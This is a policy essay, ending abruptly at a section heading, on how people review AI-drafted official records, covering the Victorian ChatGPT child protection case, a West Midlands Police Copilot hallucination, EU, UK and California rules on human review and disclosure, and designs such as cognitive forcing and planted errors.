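In two cases, official investigators have traced an AI error through the organisation that issued it. One case began in Victoria, Australia, in 2023, when a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The parents of a young child were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had to decide whether the child needed protection. The state's information commissioner published the findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024).

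The report described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. It later counted the same doll as one of the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, on the day of a hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the report's strange language and poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, and the error didn't change any decision about the child.

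The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, but claimed to have checked the output. Two people had approved the passage about the doll, but no one could defend it, and OVIC thought no human practitioner could reasonably have written it.

The department pointed out that it had policies and online training, and that the worker had broken its rules on acceptable use of technology. This argument fits the pattern Elish describes, because it puts the fault on the person using the tool. The deputy commissioner, Rachel Dixon, rejected it. She found that staff could not have learned from general policies whether or how to use something as new as ChatGPT, and that the department had not trained frontline workers, set specific rules or blocked the site. She concluded that the department had seriously breached its duties to take reasonable steps to keep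 personal information accurate and secure. The department had to tell child protection staff not to use such tools, and to block the tools until 5 November 2026.

Other evidence supports her decision. The worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for at least three months. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had opened the site within half a year. The department emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

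The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from AI or from bad practice, and sometimes disagreed. One suspect document described a family's home, with "mildew creeping up the walls" and empty pizza boxes on the kitchen counters. If the parents dispute this, somebody has to know whether a worker saw the mildew. Each user's ChatGPT account stored their prompts and the replies, but the department had no access to these records, and the worker at the centre of the case had resigned.

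A current model would be much less likely to praise the doll, and Dixon left the department free to revisit the question if models got better at understanding context. Even so, a sensible paragraph about the child's toys would not have shown that the worker had thought about the risk to the child.

### A football match that never took place

The second case concerns a report by West Midlands Police in England. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October a safety group that advises the city council decided, on police advice, to bar Maccabi's supporters from the match. After public criticism the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report. In it, they said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023.

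There was no such match. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), writes in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that a member of the force told inspectors the claim came from Microsoft Copilot and was "an AI hallucination".

The false match first appeared eight days after the group's decision, so it could not have caused the ban, although the title of OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) suggests that it did. AI may have had an earlier influence. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and some of them came from an AI search.

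Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to AI. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into a river, but Dutch police told inspectors that someone had thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed. Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called his force's figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case against the fans. If everyone had dismissed the report as an AI hallucination, the officers who exaggerated the other claims would have escaped criticism.

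Guildford had to answer for a report he couldn't explain. On 1 December he told MPs that the false match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that his force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him about the use of Copilot, which seems to have been unauthorised, but accused him of a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" for not finding out.

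The force had also lost evidence when no AI was involved. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. The two sides later disagreed about the conversation, and inspectors couldn't establish what the Dutch police had said. Discarding the first version of a record causes the same problem whether a person or an AI wrote it.

In August, the police watchdog announced that it was investigating three senior officers, a staff member and Guildford, who has left the force (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The allegations against Guildford and the others include failing to check the report or to present the risks fairly. The investigations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The watchdog is also investigating a senior detective in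 Derbyshire for alleged gross misconduct, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

The Birmingham investigation extends to the former chief constable, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame would have stopped at the staff member who typed the search. In Victoria, the regulator found the department in breach. Both results are fairer than blaming the person nearest the tool, and they complement each other. The order in Victoria changed the rules for every child protection worker but didn't specify what a manager must do before signing off a colleague's report. The Birmingham investigation won't provide training in Copilot, but it may settle what senior officers should have checked.

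All these investigators oversee public bodies, so OpenAI and Microsoft didn't have to answer for the false text. That is easier to defend for a general chatbot than for a product like Draft One, which a company designs and sells for writing official reports. ChatGPT's home screen carried a reminder that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This is good advice, but it also leaves the checking, and probably the blame, to the user.

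Both errors were unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up whether a football match took place, and the doll appeared twice in the same report. No commissioner will investigate whether Owen's report should have called him "quiet" instead of "withdrawn", so if his parents want an explanation, they will have to ask his teacher.

### What people expect from a check

Families have little say in how professionals write about them. The best evidence on what they might accept is a survey experiment that Jed Meers described at the CELCIS webinar. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026), 1,127 carers in England read about Alex, who has trouble moving around and asks the council for support. A social worker visits for about an hour, and Alex becomes tearful.

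The researchers randomly gave each carer one of three versions, in which the social worker typed notes during the visit, used an AI summary and corrected it where necessary, or used an AI summary without checking it against the recording. The carers then judged the fairness of the process on nine measures. The table gives the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed, for the 1,102 carers who passed an attention check.

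| The process ... | Typed notes | Checked AI summary | Unchecked AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| Dealt with Alex as a human being and not merely a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

Meers and colleagues found no significant difference between typed notes and a checked AI summary on six of the nine measures. The checked summary scored slightly higher on information and transparency, but those differences could easily be chance. It scored worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person, and on collecting only the information the council needed. Most ratings fell sharply without the check.

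Carers also disagreed a lot among themselves. Their answers differed most between versions on whether the process treated Alex as a person, and even there, the version explained only about 11% of the variation. The sample doesn't represent the public, or even all carers. But half the carers in it looked after somebody who had been through a needs assessment, so they knew more about the subject than most people.

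In their written comments, even those most enthusiastic about AI wanted a human to check the record. Others wanted Alex to consent to the recording, receive the summary and be able to correct it. Letting Alex correct the summary is sensible, because Alex knows things the social worker doesn't and has more reason than anyone to read it carefully. This would help less if the person were nine years old, very ill, or accused of harming a child and wanted a true statement removed.

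So carers accept AI notes if a person checks them. But they read about a good check, in which the social worker reviewed the summary "to ensure it accurately reflected what was discussed" and made corrections. Some real social workers spend two minutes skimming for glaring errors, and doctors in the simulation with faulty drafts missed two thirds of the errors. A social worker who skims the draft and never opens the recording could truthfully tell Alex that she had checked it. Her check would also match the version that carers rejected, in which nobody compared the summary with the recording.

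A weak check justifies some of the carers' trust. It will usually catch errors like the cat and the wrong name, and it gives Alex a named person to complain to. But if Alex asks why the summary mentions "low motivation", a social worker who only skimmed it may be unable to answer, although she is liable for the phrase. The carers seem to have wanted more than somebody to blame, since the social worker who checked nothing was as easy to identify as the one who checked.

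Nobody asked the carers about a check that was only a two-minute skim. The next survey could easily include that case, and councils that rely on the words "checked by a social worker" should want to know the result.

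## What the law requires of human review and disclosure

Lawmakers have written many rules on human review, mostly to make sure that a person takes part. They have written much less about what the reviewer must know or how long she must spend, so few laws would stop a social worker from skimming an AI draft for two minutes and recording that she had checked it.

If a school in England uses AI to draft a pupil's report and a teacher signs it, no law tells the teacher how to check the draft, although data protection law limits how the school may use the pupil's data and make some decisions based on the report. In Ireland, the EU's AI Act would matter too. If a police officer in California uses AI to draft a police report, the officer must disclose this and the department must keep the first draft.

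### Whether a report tool is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes heavy requirements on high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists which systems used in schools count as high-risk. Limante (2026) reproduces the four entries on education. One covers AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. Another covers AI that assesses the level of education a person should receive. The other two cover admissions and cheating in tests.

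The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI that evaluates what a pupil has learned, for example in a school report, as high-risk only if it contributes to a summative assessment used in a final decision about the pupil's path. A summative assessment leads to a grade or qualification, or comes at the end of a course, term or school year. The guidelines distinguish it from formative assessment, the running feedback that helps a pupil improve.

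In one of the Commission's examples, a learning assistant writes a report on each pupil at the end of every unit, with grades, strengths, weaknesses and recommendations. The assistant's main purpose is feedback, but the teacher also uses the reports to help decide end-of-year grades, so the assistant is high-risk.

Owen's report comes at the end of a school year, which makes it summative, but at a primary school it may have no consequences, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the tool is high-risk. The case for calling it high-risk would be much stronger if the school used the report to put Owen in a mathematics set, because the Commission also lists tools that recommend beginner, intermediate or advanced classes.

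The European Commission writes that a supplier can't make a tool low-risk simply by requiring a person to review its output, because the review doesn't change what the tool is for. A signature from Owen's teacher therefore doesn't lower the tool's risk classification. Splitting the work between tools doesn't lower it either. If one AI marks Owen's writing, another turns the marks into a report, and together they materially influence a decision about him, the two count as a single system.

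### Preparing, polishing and profiling

A tool on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it carries out a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

Preparing includes indexing files, processing speech and translating documents. A tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does more than prepare, even if a person decides afterwards. This could help councils distinguish transcription from inference, which they find hard. Annex III also covers AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public services. If an AI note-taker transcribes a conversation for such an assessment, the transcript is preparation, but a list of the family's needs and risks is probably an evaluation.

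A tool on the high-risk list cannot be exempted if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, behaviour or reliability, and the Commission expects education tools to do this often. A model that takes Owen's marks and attendance and writes that he lacks confidence is profiling him. But if no decision depends on Owen's report, the tool may not be on the list, so it could profile him and still not be high-risk.

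If his school does use the report to decide his final grade or his mathematics set, the draft guidelines would probably apply to the main ways of using AI as follows.

| What the AI does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Polishes the teacher's finished report | Exempt, if the conclusions stay the same |
| Averages marks she has already given | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Expands her bullet points | Unclear |
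| Writes up strengths and weaknesses from his marks | High-risk |
| Recommends a grade or a set | High-risk |

It is unclear whether the exemption for improving finished work covers a report written from bullet points, because the teacher has finished judging Owen but hasn't finished writing about him. The model improves her work if it only supplies the grammar, but if it adds that his quietness has held back his mathematics, it has changed the result and the exemption no longer fits. The supplier initially decides whether its tool is exempt, but must document its reasons and show them to authorities on request.

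Many teachers use a general chatbot that was not designed for school reports. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding grading in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed teachers grading with the chatbot. If the supplier does exclude grading and a school uses the chatbot for it anyway, the school may take on the supplier's legal duties.

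The list may also cover AI that uses a record but not AI that writes it. The Commission classes AI that recommends placements for pupils with special educational needs as high-risk, and notes that such a tool may consider teachers' feedback on a pupil's behaviour and social skills. Another AI may have drafted that feedback, and it might not have to meet the high-risk rules that apply to the placement tool.

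### Awareness of automation bias

If Owen's report tool is high-risk, Article 14 requires the supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the tool must let the person overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, monitor how it works, and "remain aware" of automation bias. It must also let that person interpret its output correctly and disregard or override it.

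Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no explanation for this in the Act's legislative history. They mainly object that the Act requires suppliers to make people aware of the bias, although many of its causes lie in how an organisation uses the tool. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the teacher's screen but can't stop her headteacher from allowing only five hours for thirty reports.

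Being aware that people over-rely on AI may not help much. Warnings made no difference to people who wrote with biased AI assistants, and Naito cites research in which explanations often failed to reduce automation bias. Awareness is also hard to enforce, since a teacher can know about over-reliance and still skim the next draft.

Article 26 requires the school to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article doesn't mention time, though a teacher could reasonably argue that support includes enough of it. The school must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, so Owen's parents would learn that AI was involved. Under Article 86, somebody harmed by a significant decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it.

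These articles are better than only requiring a signature, because they also address the signer's need for knowledge and authority. But a school could meet most of them without finding out whether its teachers catch errors.

### Duties postponed to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for every use listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

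Tools already on the market by then have to comply only if their suppliers significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private school could therefore keep using an older, unchanged tool indefinitely, but a state school could not if national law treats it as a public authority. Suppliers often replace the language model inside a product, and regulators will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change.

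Until the high-risk duties apply, the Act requires little of a school that drafts reports with AI. The school must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but the same regulation weakened this duty. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could, but they now don't have to guarantee any particular level for anyone. The Act already bans AI that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school could not use a tool that analysed Owen's voice and reported that he was anxious.

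The guidelines may change too. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### When a draft becomes the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so schools need to consider human review before 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law all require safeguards. A recital adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

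European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that an organisation can't avoid the article by adding a person as a token gesture, though the word "solely" seems to allow this. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Owen's teacher has the authority and knows him well, but her signature is a token gesture if she signs without reading.

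In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how the agency had calculated it, and SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

The court disagreed. It held that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to.

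A judgement drafted by an AI can play the same part as a score. Suppose an AI note-taker lists "low engagement with services" as a risk, a social worker signs the draft unread, and a panel refuses the family support mainly because of that line. Nobody on the panel met the family, and the social worker, the only person who did, never considered whether the line was true. By the court's reasoning, the AI's sentence could be the decision that matters, even though a panel of people made the final one.

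This is an argument by analogy, since the ruling concerned a probability score that one company passed to another. It is weaker for Owen's report. "Lacks confidence" may hurt, but in a report to parents it probably has no legal or similarly significant effect. And if the same school drafts the report and acts on it, the school is responsible for the whole process, so there is no gap in responsibility between two organisations.

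It would also be harder to prove that people had drawn strongly on a sentence than on a score. Anyone can count how often banks refuse people with low scores, but somebody would have to ask a panel's members how far they relied on three words in a ten-page assessment, and the members may not know. A council could at least check how often its staff change the substance of AI drafts.

If the social worker's review is genuine, however, Article 22 does not apply, so the family has no right under it to contest the decision. That is sensible if she formed a view of her own, but it gives organisations a strong reason to describe every check as genuine.

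### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

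The new wording makes explicit what European regulators had to read into "solely". But the definition matters less than it used to, because the Act also relaxed the rule that relies on it. Organisations in the UK may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter rule survives mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, which many care records and some school reports contain.

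The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation rather than simply apply it. They should consider all the input data and take other factors into account, and they need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

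A good check of Owen's report would be similar. His teacher would compare the draft with his marks and then with things that aren't in the mark book, such as the falling-out in March. But the guidance explains a test for significant decisions, and most school reports don't contain such a decision, so a teacher who skimmed 30 ordinary reports probably wouldn't breach it.

England's Department for Education relies on professional responsibility for everyday reports. Its policy paper on generative AI allows teachers to use it for administrative work, but says that the person who produces a document and their organisation remain responsible for the final version, whatever tools they used. It advises schools to keep personal data out of generative AI tools unless they really need to include it and can do so lawfully. The department's 2025 training materials suggest using AI for low-stakes marking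 and routine letters home, with the teacher checking the results.

The paper rightly names the organisation as well as the teacher, since the headteacher decides how much time the teacher gets. But it doesn't cover what a teacher should do before she signs an AI-drafted report, or whether she should form her own view of the child first. The department also sets out what a school report must contain, and could easily add something about how teachers may draft it.

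Parents in England have no specific right to a notice on the report itself. Data protection law requires schools to explain how they use pupils' data, but a school may be able to do that in a general privacy notice that few parents read.

### Disclosure and first drafts in California

California has gone further, though only for the police. SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, has applied since January 2026. It is the bill that the legislature was considering when EFF published its findings on Draft One, which doesn't keep the AI's original text. Police agencies must have a policy under which every official report written wholly or partly with AI:

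- discloses this and identifies the AI program;
- carries the officer's signature, confirming that she has reviewed the report and that the facts in it are true and correct.

The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio recordings the draft came from. A draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement, which addresses part of Axon's concern about disclosure. A defence lawyer can ask why the officer changed a sentence, but can't treat the AI's first version as something she said.

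The stored draft would settle whether the software or the officer wrote "he agreed that he took the money".

The law does less about omissions. An officer can honestly confirm that the facts in her report are true even if it doesn't mention the bottle between the driver's feet. Comparing the first draft with the final report won't reveal the bottle either, because both leave it out. Somebody would have to watch the video, which the audit trail at least makes easy to find.

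Utah passed a less strict law earlier in 2025. It requires police reports written with generative AI to include a disclaimer, and each author must certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. The law doesn't require departments to keep the first draft, so readers can't tell which sentences AI wrote.

There is little public evidence on how well police comply with either law. The version of Draft One that EFF examined would have made compliance difficult in California, because officers would have had to save the first draft themselves before editing it. A disclosure line at least lets a department find its AI-assisted reports, as the Palm Beach County sheriff's office did.

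If an officer leaves out the disclosure, the text alone is unlikely to reveal that she used AI, because experienced supervisors can't recognise AI-assisted reports. Naito similarly objects to relying on disclosure because readers who can't verify it still have to treat every document as possibly AI-generated. Audit trails help, but only for software that the department controls, so they won't record an officer pasting her notes into a chatbot on her phone.

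Disclosure can also mislead. Naito cites experiments in which labelling a text as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. An officer who dictated every fact and let software tidy the grammar would have to use the same label as one who added nothing to the AI's draft. A jury might distrust both reports equally, although the first deserves more trust.

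EU disclosure rules would do little for Owen's parents. The Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2026, as the law firm COBALT points out, and suppliers whose tools were already on the market had until 2 December to start adding machine-detectable marks to generated text. But a parent reading a printed report won't see such a mark. The duty to tell readers that AI generated a text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it.

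### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

All these rules are based on the assumption that a person who is present, informed and authorised will provide some protection. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's suggestions, and some required oversight to be "meaningful".

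He argues first that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. They rely on algorithms too much in some cases, override them wrongly in others, and often can't tell which outputs are bad. The policies therefore fail to protect anyone. He also argues that the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed tool. An agency that would hesitate to let software judge families can say that a professional always reviews the output. If something then goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the professional.

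Green wrote mainly about algorithms that predict or recommend, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The evidence on AI drafts fits his first step fairly well, since doctors in a simulation missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. His second step fits the suppliers of AI note-takers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, who all relied on a human in the loop.

He wants to reverse the burden of proof rather than have agencies remove the person. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

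Weak oversight is still better than none. The social worker who deleted the invented suicidal thoughts may have spared a family a great deal of trouble. Green, however, objects to how agencies use the promise of oversight when they decide to buy a system.

Others might argue that it doesn't matter how well people check an AI's work if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Naito rejects this for fields where anyone can submit documents, because total failures rise if the number of documents grows faster than the error rate falls. Naito's objection doesn't apply to schools, where the number of reports is fixed. The argument is therefore strong there for wrong dates and invented targets, but not for the choice between describing a pupil as "quiet" or "withdrawn".

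A third reply is that people review records for reasons other than accuracy. The carers who read about Alex's assessment wanted a person to check the AI's summary, and families want somebody to talk to when they disagree with a summary. Green's argument allows for these reasons, but such a check works only if the reviewer can explain the record.

The most practical objection to Green's test is the cost of a trial, which no primary school could run before adopting a report-writing tool. Nobody asked teachers to prove that they could write accurate reports by hand, and if every new tool had to pass the test, schools might wait years for software that would save their teachers a weekend's work. But schools wouldn't each need their own evidence. A supplier or the Department for Education could plant errors in a tool's drafts, give a few hundred teachers as much time to check them as schools really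 allow, and publish how many errors the teachers caught.

Before using a high-risk system, public bodies will have to assess its effects on people's rights under the EU AI Act and describe how they will arrange human oversight, but they won't have to show that this oversight works. Suppliers of education tools will mostly assess their own compliance. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should draw on current research into automation bias and hold both suppliers and users to account. Those standards are late, so they could still include tests with real reviewers.

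Planting errors would test whether teachers notice a wrong mark or an invented target, but not whether a teacher had a view of Owen before she read the draft.

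## Ways to design the work so that people keep the judgement

A school can use software that holds back an AI draft about Owen until his teacher has written down her own view of him. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it interrupts people's quick, habitual response and makes them think. Other methods limit what the AI may write, make its errors easier to find, or bring in a second person. All these methods take time, and researchers have tested most of them only on tasks much simpler than describing a child, or not at all.

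### Judging before reading the draft

In the best-known test of cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

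When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away found the right ingredient 8% of the time. The figure was 27% with the three forcing designs and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice. Averaged over all the questions, forcing made no difference, and both groups with AI did better than people without it.

Buçinca and colleagues did not find that deciding before seeing the AI's answer worked better than waiting half a minute for it. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked least.

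Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, and others answered what-if questions about changing one of its steps. The questions about assumptions worked better than the what-if questions, but neither significantly reduced the number of faulty drafts people accepted, compared with asking no questions. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a school shouldn't choose a method by asking teachers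 which they prefer.

Those questions were about the AI's plan, so people were still thinking about the AI's text. A teacher who records her own view before seeing the AI's has to think about Owen. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that order, in medical diagnosis. Doctors who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the doctors who saw the AI's answers first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

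This is weaker evidence against judging first than it looks, because the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors, so the doctors had little to gain by sticking to their own views. No AI has that advantage over a teacher in judging why Owen is quiet.

The trial also shows how the method can go wrong. Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first didn't always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. The AI also copied the doctors. In a sample of cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, and 3% of the time if it had gone first. If Owen's teacher wants a second opinion from an AI, it should write its opinion before it sees hers, because otherwise she can learn very little from its agreement.

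People who record their own view first can still be swayed by the AI. In a test by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but still moved about halfway towards its figure on average. A written view at least lets the teacher see that she has changed her mind and ask herself why.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite research in which starting a task alone helped people think critically if they had enough time. In their own study, 24 people tried six ways of slowing down a chatbot, including one that made them draft an answer before the chatbot replied. All six increased the work, the time taken and people's sense that the text was theirs, but had mixed effects on memory.

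On this evidence, judging before seeing the draft may not make a report much more accurate. It is still worth doing for a record, because the report can't reflect the teacher's view of Owen if she hasn't formed one. She can get around the method by typing "doing fine" to unlock the draft, and she probably will if she has ten minutes per report.

### Leaving only the wording to AI

The criminologist Ian Adams recommends using AI "middle-to-middle". On RTI International's podcast, he suggests that officers start with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, have the model turn it into decent English, and then go through every sentence to finish the report. This leaves officers to choose what matters.

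People seem to feel more responsible for text that AI has only edited than for text it has written. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which writers felt less ownership of a text when the AI acted as its writer than when it acted as its editor.

But that feeling is a poor guide to who decided what. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people each wrote work documents, including two with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time when asked. Their sense of ownership fell by up to a point on a seven-point scale. When the AI imitated their style, they regained almost half a point but also put more of its text into their documents. A tool that learned to write like Owen's teacher could make her more comfortable with sentences she hadn't thought about.

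A limit on length would protect the teacher better. One of the chatbots that Chen and Gero built required at least 20 words from the user and kept its reply to about half the length of the user's message. A school could have its tool write no more words than the teacher put in, which would leave the model little room to pad the report or add its own conclusions. The teacher would have to type or dictate more, and parents would get shorter reports, which may be no loss. She could get round the limit by padding her notes. Chen and Gero expected people to do this and had to stop repeated text from counting.

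Even a short draft can contain a "because" that the teacher never wrote, so she needs a quick way to find such additions.

### Evidence links and blanks

Software can link each sentence of a draft to its source, such as a line in the teacher's notes or a moment in a recording. The links are meant mainly to expose fabrications, since a sentence with no source stands out.

Links should work if they make checking easy enough. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations made people rely less on wrong AI answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. Clicking on "still hesitates over his tables" and seeing the June test takes a few seconds, while finding it in the mark book might take a minute.

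People may also treat the link as proof. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without judging its content. Showing the teacher the source next to the sentence is probably better than giving her a footnote to click. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested people on finding the shortest path through a network and on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

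A link can't show what was left out, but the software can also list the notes that no sentence has used. Owen's teacher, who has a page of notes on him, could read that list in a minute and see that the falling-out in March is missing from the report. The method is less useful for an hour's recorded conversation, because a short record leaves out nearly all of it. A model would have to select which omissions to show the social worker, and it might leave out the grandmother's offer again.

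Blanks, like those in Draft One's police reports, are for information that the source didn't contain. Christian Quinn, the former deputy police chief, used a similar method on paper long before AI. He told RTI International that at least one in ten reports of a stolen car is false, so he gave patrol officers a sheet of questions, such as whether the owner could account for the keys or was behind on the payments. The owner then had to commit to an answer at the start, instead of having several days to work on a story. Adams thinks AI tools that prompt officers with questions could be useful too, but doesn't know of any evaluation of one.

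People should be able to answer "I don't know" to any question on a form. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who can get advice from an AI are less willing to admit that they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and the researchers reward accuracy. In one of its studies, AI advice reduced the share of such admissions by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18 percentage points. If the form asks why Owen is quiet, it should accept "I don't know yet", and the AI should not suggest a reason.

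Filling in a blank may take the teacher a few seconds, or she may need to talk to Owen first. She can avoid this by typing "n/a" or the same stock phrase for every child, but a deputy head could easily spot that by reading thirty answers in a row.

### Planted errors

Some tools test whether people read the draft at all. Draft One can insert nonsense for the officer to remove. Stanley gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. The setting is optional, and Axon's chief executive has conceded that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

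The Federation of American Scientists objects that these errors are unlike the ones AI makes, so finding them may prove little. Its memo describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected reports containing fabrications, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. This was only an exercise, and the officers had not been trained to edit AI text, but an officer who notices an error about a squirrel could easily miss a false statement like that one.

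Planted errors would be more useful for estimating how many real ones get through:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose a school plants 20 errors in its drafts and the teachers find 12 of them, or 60%. They also find 30 real errors. The drafts therefore had an estimated 50 real errors (30 ÷ 0.6), and about 20 are still there. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors are so obvious that the teachers find all 20, the estimate of remaining real errors will be zero, however many the teachers missed.

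A realistic planted error might move Owen's falling-out from March to May. Spearing's experiment with police reports found that false details in a draft can distort the reader's memory, so the software should point out any planted error the teacher misses and block the report until she has removed it. It should also vary the number of errors and sometimes plant none, or she will stop reading carefully once she has found one.

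Another Draft One setting, which Davis describes in *Faster police reports, less paperwork*, makes officers change or add a minimum percentage of the words before saving a report. This seems a worse idea, because an officer can meet the target by rephrasing sentences that were fine. The doctors in Biro's simulation often edited a faulty draft without correcting the error.

### AI as critic

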